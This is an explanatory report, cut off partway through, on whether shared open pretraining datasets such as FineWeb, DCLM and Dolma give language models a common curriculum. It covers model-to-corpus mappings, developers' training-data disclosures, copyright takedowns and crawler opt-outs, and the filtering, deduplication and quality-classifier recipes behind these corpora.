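# Shared Open Pretraining Datasets and Whether They Give Language Models a Common Curriculum

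## The shared corpora and what it means for models to share them

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text from which a language model first learns to predict the next word. Today's corpora hold trillions of words, most of them from the public web. Several research groups and companies have put theirs online for anyone to download. Developers have trained many language models on a few of these collections (C4, The Pile, RefinedWeb, Dolma, FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline), and they also reuse a few methods of deciding which web pages to keep.

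The recurrence raises two questions. Are many models trained on a common body of text, and do those models come out alike, with the same values, mistakes and gaps? Training on the same text doesn't guarantee similar models, because developers change their models a good deal after pretraining. Models could also come out alike without any common text.

Comparing shared pretraining datasets to a literary canon or a national curriculum implies that whoever chooses the common reading also shapes what a generation of readers takes to be known and normal. It also implies that a few dataset builders have this kind of influence over language models whose developers never agreed on a syllabus.

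### What next-word prediction passes on

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a document the model takes the tokens so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average of

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *q* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Let *p* stand for the frequency with which each token really follows each context in the corpus. The expected loss per token then splits in two:

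$$\mathbb{E}[L] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The second measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the corpus's frequencies, and it reaches zero only when the two match. So two models developed independently, with different designs, have the same target if they train on the same corpus. This is the theoretical reason to expect a shared corpus to produce similar models. It's only a partial reason, since real models miss the target in ways that depend on their size, design and length of training.

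The formula does not separate facts from norms. Predicting what follows "Water freezes at" depends on a fact, while predicting what follows "She found a wallet on the pavement and" depends on what people in the corpus's stories and advice columns do with lost wallets. Some evidence from real training data supports this. In August 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, described work by a Georgia Tech team that traced social reasoning in Ai2's Olmo models back to the training text. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, dialogue-rich, interpersonal writing had an outsized influence on the ability. But a model can reason well about what people expect without sharing their values. A corpus also contains opposing norms, and a model trained on it can continue a sermon or a ransom note. The model learns something closer to a set of defaults,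 along with the cues that switch between them.

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it on example answers, preferences or rewards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens and that base-model development took more than 90% of all computation. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the post-training of the Olmo 3 family, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. These proportions don't measure how much each stage influences the assistant, because post-training directly targets its behavior.

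### Common Crawl and the corpora cut from it

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that has archived web pages since the late 2000s and gives the archive away. The archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), with blogspot.com, wikipedia.org, ebay.com and europa.eu among its most frequent domains. It leaves out pages that require a login, including a lot of social media.

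Raw crawl data is poor training material because it is full of menus, spam and copies. Builders therefore run it through a filtering recipe that extracts the text, applies rules, removes duplicates and often scores what remains. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left after rules and deduplication, under 4%. Paris et al. (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, point out that no later step can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. The crawler's choices therefore limit every corpus in the table below, except for the parts that come from elsewhere.

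Dataset builders disagree about how much text should come from sources other than web crawls. *The Pile* (2021), from the research collective EleutherAI, combined 22 collections and gave Common Crawl only 18% of the weight. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, found that models trained on well-filtered web text alone beat models trained on The Pile. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, included papers, code, books, Reddit posts and encyclopedias, though about 81% of their tokens still came from Common Crawl. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used web text to build DCLM-Baseline, the reference entry for a dataset-building competition. The Common Pile, which Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Common Pile v0.1*, relies least on web pages. It contains only public-domain and openly licensed text,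 and web pages supply 260 of its roughly 7,600 gigabytes.

| Corpus | Maker, year | Size (tokens unless stated) | Source | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Google, 2020 | about 160 billion | one Common Crawl snapshot, April 2019 | some of its filters live on in Dolma and FineWeb |
| The Pile | EleutherAI, 2021 | 825 GiB | 22 collections | offline after copyright takedowns; Common Pile |
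| RefinedWeb | Technology Innovation Institute and LightOn, 2023 | 5 trillion, of which 600 billion public | Common Crawl | FineWeb, at first an open replication |
| RedPajama | Together, 2023 | 1.2 trillion | imitation of the data behind Meta's LLaMA | version 2: 30 trillion, lightly filtered |
| Dolma | Ai2, 2024 | 3 trillion | six sources, mostly Common Crawl | Dolma 3 (2025): 5.9 trillion |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face, 2024 | 15 trillion, now 18.5 trillion | Common Crawl since 2013 | version 1.4.0 (July 2025); FineWeb2 for other languages |
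| FineWeb-Edu | Hugging Face, 2024 | 1.3 trillion | educational pages from FineWeb | Stack-Edu (2025), a similar selection of code |
| DCLM-Baseline | University of Washington, Apple and others, 2024 | 3.8 trillion | Common Crawl before 2023 | Dolma 3 reuses its text pool and much of its recipe |
| Common Pile v0.1 | EleutherAI, University of Toronto and others, 2025 | 8 terabytes | 30 openly licensed sources | – |

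The published sizes of these corpora are approximate. Counts for C4 range from 156 billion tokens, in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default* (2026), to about 360 billion, in the RefinedWeb paper. Teams split text into tokens differently, which explains some of the gap but probably not all.

Dataset builders have since collected text that the older English web corpora left out. FineWeb2 applies Hugging Face's processing to other languages and contains almost three trillion words, according to its catalogue entry (*FineWeb2*, 2025). Its dataset page (Hugging Face, *fineweb-2*) now lists more than 1,800 languages. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* contains over three trillion tokens from PDF files. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) assembled *Common Corpus*, which contains about two trillion tokens of uncopyrighted or permissively licensed text in many languages.

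### Why builders release corpora and others reuse them

The first reason to share a corpus is cost. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that running a web crawler at scale takes significant resources and expertise, which is why so many builders start from Common Crawl. Filtering the crawl is also expensive. To choose FineWeb's filtering steps, the team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, trained more than 70 small models over an estimated 80,000 hours of H100 processor time. At the two dollars an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume for the same chip, that comes to about $160,000 before training any model for practical use. The *FineWeb Datasheet* states that the release is meant to make language-model training more accessible, and a developer who downloads the dataset doesn't have to repeat those experiments.

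Researchers also use common datasets because they make experiments comparable. Li and colleagues complain that rival claims about data usually rest on models that also differ in design, computing budget and training settings, so nobody can tell whether the data made the difference. To isolate the effect of the data, they have participants select what they like from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens, train models with a prescribed procedure and evaluate them on the same 53 tests.

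Some of the likeness between corpora is deliberate. Together built RedPajama to reproduce the training data of LLaMA, which Meta had described but not released. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb* page, that corpus was originally a fully open replication of RefinedWeb. Soldaini and colleagues designed Dolma to be consistent with earlier recipes so that findings about it would carry over to models whose developers keep their data private. An open corpus that resembled nothing in commercial use would be less useful for research.

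Developers still release models together with their training data. Ai2 did so on 30 November 2026 with five small base models, and its *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a successor to Pythia, a 2023 model family that researchers had used as a common test bed for years.

### The same files, the same recipe or the same source

"These models share data" can mean three things, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let *w(x)* be how often a page *x* turns up in a crawl, and *f(x)* the chance that a filtering recipe keeps it. Leaving duplicates aside, the resulting corpus has the distribution

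$$p(x) \propto w(x)\,f(x)$$

Models share a source when they have only *w* in common. For example, *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) traces Google's T5, OpenAI's GPT-3, the multilingual model BLOOM and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon to Common Crawl, each through a different corpus. "Source" here has to mean the public web rather than Common Crawl in particular. Paris et al. report that the web portions of GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM are built on Common Crawl, but OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers, as Penedo et al. note in the FineWeb paper, and separate crawlers will still find many of the same pages.

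Models share a recipe when they have *f* in common, even if their pages differ. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) processed a Common Crawl snapshot with steps similar to FineWeb's, using Hugging Face's published software, but left out quality filtering to keep the text diverse. The result was a separate dataset of around 200 billion tokens, made largely by FineWeb's rules.

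Models share files when their developers download the same released dataset. Soldaini and colleagues record that GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia all trained on The Pile. When the dataset is very large, though, developers who sample from it may train on mostly different text. Two developers who each drew 350 billion tokens at random from FineWeb's original 15 trillion would share only about 2% of their tokens, not counting pages that recur from one snapshot to the next. If both used Hugging Face's ready-made 350-billion-token sample, they would share all of it.

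Models should be alike in different ways depending on the sense in which they share a corpus. Two models trained on the same documents can pick up the same particulars, such as a wrong date that appears on one obscure site or a passage that both can recite. If the models share only a recipe, there is no reason to expect this unless their crawls overlap heavily. However, the same kinds of page should be missing from both models' training data, and the same style of writing should be over-represented, whichever year each crawl dates from. Models that share only a source should have in common only what is widespread on the web as a whole, such as popular misconceptions, the dominance of a few languages, and the absence of content behind a login.

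The effect of switching datasets depends on why models resemble each other. If the only reason is a shared source, replacing FineWeb with another web corpus would change little, and there would be little point in urging developers to do it. They would need a collection with different origins, such as the Common Pile, to make much difference. If the resemblance comes from sharing the same files, switching should remove much of it. If it comes from a shared recipe, the result depends on whether the new corpus reuses the old one's filters, as many do.

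Real cases mix the three kinds of sharing. For the web part of Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues reused text that the DCLM team had already extracted wherever the crawls overlapped. They followed DCLM's rules with minor modifications and trained their quality classifier (a small model that scores pages) partly on the same examples of good writing. Then they removed duplicates more aggressively than DCLM had and rebalanced the topics towards science and software. A model trained on Dolma 3 and one trained on DCLM-Baseline therefore share a source, much of a recipe and an unknown fraction of their documents.

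Benchmark scores are a poor measure of how much a change of corpus matters. Li and colleagues found that changing only the details of the quality classifier, with the source held fixed, could raise a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 35% to 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Corpora by quite different writers can also yield nearly the same scores. InfoQ (2026) reports that Hugging Face made a corpus called FineTranslations by machine-translating non-English web text into English. In the company's internal experiments, models trained on it performed about as well as models trained on FineWeb, although the text reportedly keeps much of the cultural context of the original languages. Finding out whether values and mistakes carry over requires separate tests.

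### What outsiders can check

What developers publish determines how firmly anyone can establish that their models share training data. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) sorts models into three groups. Proprietary models come with neither parameters nor training data. Open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 3, come with parameters that anyone can download and run, but without the training text. Fully open models, such as Olmo, Marin and the Swiss model Apertus, come with both, and usually with the training code and intermediate versions too.

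Outsiders can compare training files directly only for fully open models. Soldaini and colleagues observe that the most powerful models increasingly come from a few organisations that withhold most details of their development. Li and colleagues note that even the open-weight Llama, Mistral and Gemma models come with at most a coarse description of their data. For these models, evidence of a common curriculum has to come from partial disclosures and any traces the training text has left in their behaviour.

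## Which models were trained on which corpora

The firmest evidence that models share training data comes from developers' published lists of what they used. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared these lists for seven models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. For a study of political content, they wanted models with as little training text in common as possible. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, partly because several of the others overlapped heavily with Olmo.

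### Models with published data

The table below combines their comparison with a few other disclosures. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes an encoder, a type of model used mostly to classify and retrieve text. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, which the institute released in July 2026. Kandpal and colleagues trained the Comma models on their own openly licensed corpus. The rows for LLaMA and SmolLM2 follow technical reports from Meta and Hugging Face, respectively.

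| Model | Year | Main pretraining corpora | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 (Meta) | 2023 | Meta's own selection from Common Crawl (67%), C4 (15%), code, books, Wikipedia, papers | Meta |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 2023 | The Pile | Ceron and colleagues |
| Falcon2 11B (Technology Innovation Institute) | 2024 | RefinedWeb, plus preprints, books and forum posts | Ceron and colleagues |
| EuroLLM (European consortium) | 2024 | FineWeb-Edu, RedPajama version 2, several multilingual web corpora | Ceron and colleagues |
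| SmolLM2 (Hugging Face) | 2024 | FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, Stack-Edu | Hugging Face |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 2025 | FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline, Dolmino | Ceron and colleagues |
| Marin 8B (Stanford-led open project) | 2025 | DCLM-Baseline, Nemotron-CC, Dolma, Dolmino | Ceron and colleagues |
| Comma (EleutherAI and others) | 2025 | Common Pile | Kandpal and colleagues |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 2025 | FineWeb2, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Edu | Ceron and colleagues |
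| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | 2025 | Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 | Ceron and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative) | 2026 | FineWeb2, DCLM-Edu, Nemotron-CC version 2.1, FinePDFs-Edu | Swiss National AI Institute |
| UltraBERT | 2026 | DCLM (44.1%), FineWeb-Edu (22.8%), Stack-Edu (14.0%) | *UltraBERT* |

DCLM-Edu contains educational pages selected from DCLM-Baseline. Nemotron-CC is NVIDIA's version of Common Crawl. Dolmino is a smaller, more heavily filtered mixture that Ai2 uses late in pretraining.

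The older developers in the table mostly built their own corpora, although Meta took 15% of LLaMA's training mix from Google's C4. Since 2024, FineWeb and DCLM have been used almost everywhere. Five of the seven models that Ceron and colleagues compared were trained on some version of FineWeb or DCLM, and the two exceptions, Pythia and Falcon2, are the oldest of the seven. UltraBERT is an extreme case, with 81% of its two trillion training tokens coming from three datasets that anyone can download.

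### What an overlap count measures

Ceron and colleagues count seven datasets that Olmo 3 shares with SmolLM3, seven with Marin 8B and two with Apertus 8B. The seven shared with Marin are Dolma, Dolmino, DCLM-Baseline, Wikipedia, a set of scientific preprints, a collection of academic papers called peS2o, and FLAN, which consists of language tasks rewritten as instructions. These counts are by name, and the datasets differ greatly in size. English Wikipedia has a few billion tokens, while DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion. Some of the seven also overlap, since Dolma and Dolmino include text from DCLM and FineWeb.

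Olmo and Apertus share text from two sources, DCLM and FineWeb, which are the largest on the list. They may have nearly as much text in common as the other pairs, which each share seven sources.

The paper's text discusses Olmo 3, but the column in the comparison is labeled Olmo 2, and Ai2 assembled new web data between the two versions. The Olmo counts are probably right for Olmo 2 and only roughly right for Olmo 3.

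A better measure would weight each page by how much of the training it made up:

$$O(A,B) = \sum_x \min\{p_A(x),\, p_B(x)\}$$

Here *p_A(x)* is the share of model A's training tokens that came from page *x*, including repeats. The result is 0 for two models with no pages in common and 1 for two models with identical training mixtures. Dataset names alone aren't enough to calculate it, but UltraBERT's published percentages give an upper limit. A model trained only on DCLM could have no more than 44.1% of its text in common with UltraBERT, leaving aside pages that also appear in UltraBERT's other sources.

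The true figure could be much lower. *UltraBERT* reports 756 billion distinct tokens from DCLM, about a fifth of the corpus's published size. If those tokens are a sample, another developer that lists DCLM could have used mostly different pages. If they are what remained after deduplication, the two models would have much more data in common. The Swiss developers also ran the public datasets through their own filters for toxic text, personal data and sites that had opted out.

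Models with no dataset names in common can still overlap. The comparison lists preprints and books for both Olmo and Falcon2. The Pile, listed as a single entry for Pythia, contains copies of Wikipedia and scientific preprints, as well as some Common Crawl text. So Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia have few files in common but still share the web as a source. If the three turn out alike, that shared source is a likely explanation, whereas identical files are not.

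### What the leading developers disclose

The best-known census of Common Crawl's use, published in 2024 by Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation, covers only models released between 2019 and October 2023. Of the 47 text-generating models he examined, at least 30 had trained on some filtered version of Common Crawl. Many of those models came with papers that described their data. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, for instance, reports that filtered Common Crawl text made up 60% of the training mix.

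The nearest thing to a newer count comes from the summaries of training content that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish on an official template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each summary includes a list of all large publicly available datasets. The trade publication PYMNTS explains that developers must also list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, by amount of data, or the top 5% for small companies. If developers complied fully, outsiders could see which leading models share a corpus.

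In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reproduced everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the training data of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3, which came to a short passage each. Tech Policy Press reported in March 2026, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, that the leading developers had still not published the required summaries of their training data. Most published them only around 2 August, when enforcement began.

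OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists only one large public dataset, Common Crawl. OpenAI also listed only Common Crawl for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, names Common Crawl and "specialized datasets available through platforms like GitHub and HuggingFace". These may include FineWeb or DCLM-Baseline, which are both on Hugging Face, but so are many other datasets.

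Google and SpacexAI (formerly xAI) disclosed less. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes only sectors such as education, government and law in the space for dataset names. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) refers to publicly available sources from the internet.

Two of these four developers confirm a shared source, but none confirms shared files or a shared recipe. Naming Common Crawl doesn't identify which data a developer used, since the archive has many snapshots. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, found that most providers' summaries mention well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none lists the specific websites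 the provider crawled.

The template is ambiguous about filtered datasets. Under its instructions, which the Swiss National AI Institute left in its own summary, developers should not report a filtered version of a ready-made collection as a separate dataset. The rule seems to be meant for a developer's own filtering. But FineWeb is a filtered version of Common Crawl, and a company that had downloaded it might argue that "Common Crawl" was a complete answer. An entry of "Common Crawl" therefore doesn't show whether a company developed its own filtering method or reused Hugging Face's.

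The summaries also give no proportions. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that developers say only whether they used a kind of source, and that nobody audits their answers. Readers therefore can't tell whether Common Crawl makes up half of GPT-6 Astra's text or a twentieth.

Developers are a little more specific about sources that their competitors lack. SpacexAI mentions posts from the social network X and anonymised data from the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic acquired physical texts. OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, and has partnerships that can include access to unpublished archives. These sources should make the models' training data less alike. Synthetic text could have the opposite effect, because two companies that trained on text from the same third-party model would share material that doesn't appear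 on any list of web corpora. OpenAI says it uses third-party models, as well as its own, to generate training data.

Other disclosure schemes add little information about which corpora models were trained on. California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers to publish "high-level" information about training data since 1 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad descriptions. The encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* says they addressed all twelve of the law's categories without naming a dataset. xAI sued over the law on 29 December 2025.

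Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades developers in its Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the December 2025 edition, the *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* cites as evidence a passage in which Anthropic describes "a proprietary mix" of public web text, third-party data, paid contractors' work and data from users who had opted in.

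### Open-weight models with undisclosed data

Developers who release a model's parameters are often no more open about its training data than developers who don't. Mistral AI (2026) names Common Crawl as training data for its open-weight Ministral 3 8B but describes the model's other public datasets only in general terms. The software developer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the data document that the American company Thinking Machines released with its open-weight model Inkling. The document mentions content from the open internet, public repositories and third parties.

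It is even harder to tell which corpora Chinese open-weight models were trained on. In August, AIAL found a training-data summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now also lists DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, but has nothing from Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, or Moonshot, the maker of Kimi.

The same tracker shows how disclosure varies between developers. It lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that AIAL believes should have one. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) devised the method for grading each summary's transparency and usefulness.

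| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative) | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

The grades cover the whole document, including topics like user data and illegal content, so they are only a rough guide to whether anyone can identify a corpus. AIAL also scores each part of a summary. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's section on public datasets about 18 out of 100 for completeness, and notes that the section describes no individual dataset except Common Crawl.

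### How far the common stock reaches

Fully open models usually reuse existing corpora. Most of the recent ones in the first table draw on FineWeb, DCLM or both, often as their main source of web text. A researcher who finds the same quirk in several of these models should first suspect the data.

However, few people use those models. Most people who talk to a language model use an assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and the published documents on these confirm training on Common Crawl at most. AIAL's tracker counts models without recording how much each is used, so a share weighted by use can't be calculated from it. But that share would clearly be far below five in seven if it counted only models with a documented link to FineWeb or DCLM.

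Secrecy would partly explain the low figure. OpenAI says it trains on multi-domain text datasets that third parties distribute through public repositories, which could describe FineWeb or many other collections. A company that wants more than ten trillion tokens also has an obvious reason to include a free corpus that others have already cleaned. But the leading developers run their own crawlers and have the staff to write their own filters, so they need ready-made corpora much less than a university group does. The leading laboratories probably reuse some of these corpora, but the disclosures don't show how much.

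GPT-6 Astra's filters are unknown, which limits what anyone can conclude about it from open models. If their builders' filters gave Olmo and SmolLM3 a blind spot, GPT-6 Astra may not share it.

### Takedowns, opt-outs and licensed collections

Shared datasets can also change after release. The Pile originally included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta also used to train LLaMA. In August 2023, the site hosting Books3 removed it after a complaint from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. Kandpal and colleagues cite The Pile as an example of a dataset affected by copyright takedowns, and argue that the risk of takedowns discourages developers from sharing training data.

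A takedown affects future models more than existing ones. Pythia still has whatever it learned from The Pile. Copies of the corpus also still circulate, and Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from a deduplicated 451-gigabyte version. But later developers may get an edited copy or none. AIAL found that providers rarely explain what they do when a public dataset they rely on disappears.

More website owners have also been blocking AI crawlers, with a sharp rise from mid-2023, according to Kandpal and colleagues. Owners usually do this through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, estimated in 2024 that these files had fully closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4 within a year, and 28% of those from its most actively maintained sources.

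A corpus keeps the text of a site that later opts out unless someone removes it. For Apertus, the Swiss National AI Institute identified sites that were blocking at least one common AI crawler in January 2025 and deleted their pages from every crawl back to 2013. OpenAI says it also applies opt-outs to public web datasets, and refers in particular to instructions for its own crawler, GPTBot. Because a site can block one company's crawler and allow another's, two developers with these policies could download the same corpus and train on different parts of it, though both would leave out sites that block every AI crawler.

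Openly licensed collections can avoid these disputes. Besides their own Common Corpus, Langlais and colleagues list the Open License Corpus (228 billion tokens), KL3M (1.2 trillion, mostly from US federal documents) and the Common Pile (1 trillion). They note that these three are only in English, which limits them to English speakers.

The licensed collections are also small by current standards. Including Common Corpus's two trillion tokens, they total about 4.4 trillion before duplicates across collections are removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpacexAI each report more than ten trillion tokens of text. A developer on that scale could add licensed text to a web corpus, but could replace the web corpus only by repeating the licensed documents several times. The licensed collections also partly overlap with the older corpora, since the Common Pile includes openly licensed pages from Common Crawl.

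## How the filtering recipes work and how one corpus inherits them from another

A developer who trains on DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu inherits many earlier decisions about which web pages to keep. Most builders extract the text from each page, identify its language, filter it with fixed rules, remove duplicates, score what is left with a small model, and mix the result with other sources, in roughly that order. *OLMo* (2024) lists nearly the same steps for the first version of Dolma, although Dolma's quality filter used rules instead of a model.

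### Text extraction and language

Common Crawl offers each page as raw HTML and as plain text, but the plain text includes menus, sign-up prompts and copyright notices. Li and colleagues give the example of a 1990 New York Times list of flea markets, where the site's navigation takes up more lines than the article.

C4's builders used the plain text. The teams behind RefinedWeb and FineWeb instead extracted text from the HTML with a program called trafilatura. For DCLM, Li and colleagues chose resiliparse, which is about eight times faster and keeps about 10% more text. With either program, their models' average score on 22 benchmarks was at least 2.5 points higher than with the plain text. Two corpora built with different programs can contain slightly different versions of the same page. On the flea-market page, for example, resiliparse kept a notice about the newspaper's archive that trafilatura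 removed.

Next, a classifier estimates which language the page is in. C4's builders kept a page only if the classifier gave English a probability of at least 0.99. The threshold was 0.65 for RefinedWeb and FineWeb, and 0.3 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC. Higher thresholds are more likely to exclude English with unusual spelling or many borrowed words.

### C4's rules and what later builders did with them

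C4 has the oldest rules of the main open corpora. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper in which Google's researchers introduced it, gives them as follows:

- Keep a line only if it ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
- Keep a line only if it has at least three words, and a page only if it has at least five sentences.
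- Drop any page that contains a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", a public blocklist.
- Drop any line that contains the word "Javascript".
- Drop any page that contains the placeholder text "lorem ipsum".
- Drop any page that contains a curly bracket, because programming languages use it and ordinary prose doesn't.
- If the same three sentences occur in a row more than once in the corpus, keep only one copy.

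C4's rules delete any line that lacks end punctuation, such as a full stop, and delete the whole page if it contains even one word on a blocklist. Together with the language threshold, these rules reduced one month's crawl to about 750 gigabytes. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes two other releases, one without the blocklist and one with no filter except language, so a developer who reports training on "C4" could mean any of the three.

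Penedo and colleagues rejected the blocklist when they built RefinedWeb, because such rules can easily block medical and legal pages. They filtered by web address instead, using a list of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. To filter the text, they borrowed rules from MassiveText, a private corpus that DeepMind built for its Gopher model. These rules remove pages with an abnormal length, too many symbols or too much repetition. About 48% of the original pages remained after language identification, 23% after the rules, and little more than a tenth after deduplication. The team used no quality classifier, to avoid adding further biases.

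For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues started from much of RefinedWeb's setup and then added most of C4's rules. They left out the one on final punctuation, which removed around 30% of the tokens by itself. Instead, FineWeb drops a page if any of these is true:

- No more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation.
- At least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines.
- At least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

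These three rules together removed about 22% of the tokens. It is less clear whether FineWeb also uses C4's blocklist of banned words. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a corpus built from FineWeb, states that FineWeb applies all of C4's quality rules except final punctuation. But the FineWeb paper, which is the better authority on its own recipe, doesn't mention the blocklist among the C4 rules that the team tested and adopted.

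FineWeb kept the curly-bracket rule, which removed 2.8% of the tokens in the team's test. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) also lists the rule for MADLAD-400, a multilingual corpus. Because of such rules, FineWeb probably contains little code, and the team advises developers in its documentation to add some from elsewhere. Many use the same code collection, Stack-Edu.

### Removing duplicates

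FineWeb's builders look for near-copies with a method called MinHash. The program splits each document into overlapping sequences of five words, converts every sequence to a number with a hash function, and records the smallest. If *s* is the share of their combined sequences that two documents have in common, they get the same smallest number with probability *s*. FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if they match on all eight numbers in at least one group, which happens with probability

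$$P = 1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

Documents that are 75% similar have a 77% chance of a match, and documents that are 85% similar have a 98.8% chance.

The builders also have to decide how much of the corpus to search for duplicates at once. When the FineWeb team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, they were left with 4 trillion tokens and almost no improvement in scores. In one of the oldest snapshots, a model trained on the 10% of text that survived was worse than one trained on the 90% they had removed. They switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens before the later filters. A page that stayed online unchanged for years can therefore appear dozens of times in FineWeb.

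Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Nemotron-CC* that around 80% of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline consists of near-duplicates. By their count, 0.2 trillion of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens are distinct, as are 1.0 trillion of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion. These corpora can therefore contribute much less distinct text to a common curriculum than their published sizes suggest, but models see parts of that text many times.

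For Ai2's Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates across the whole collection and then deliberately repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. How often a page appears in Dolma 3 therefore depends mostly on its topic and score, while in FineWeb it depends partly on how often Common Crawl found the page.

### The two classifiers

Rules can remove spam and broken pages, but they don't rank the pages that remain. Two small classifiers now do much of that ranking for open corpora.

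To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 web pages for educational value, from 0 to 5. The prompt's criterion is whether a page would be useful for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". A page earns its third point by coherently introducing concepts relevant to school curricula. The fifth requires text that is easy to follow and contains nothing complex. The team aimed the prompt at younger pupils so that Llama wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts.

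Rating all of FineWeb with Llama would have been too expensive, so the team trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. An existing model converts each page to a list of numbers, and a linear regression predicts Llama's score from them. The team rounds the prediction and keeps pages that score 3 or more, which leaves just under 9% of FineWeb's tokens. A threshold of 2 would leave about 36%. On pages held back from training, the classifier reached 82% on F1, a measure that combines false positives and false negatives. But the test used Llama's ratings as the correct answers, so the figure doesn't show whether teachers would agree with them.

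For DCLM, Li and colleagues instead trained fastText, a simple program that classifies text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, to separate 200,000 good examples from 200,000 ordinary web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. The other half came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each Reddit example combined a question that had at least three replies with its top-rated answer, which needed a score of at least 5 from Reddit users.

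Because the two groups are the same size, a well-calibrated classifier's score for a page *x* is approximately

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

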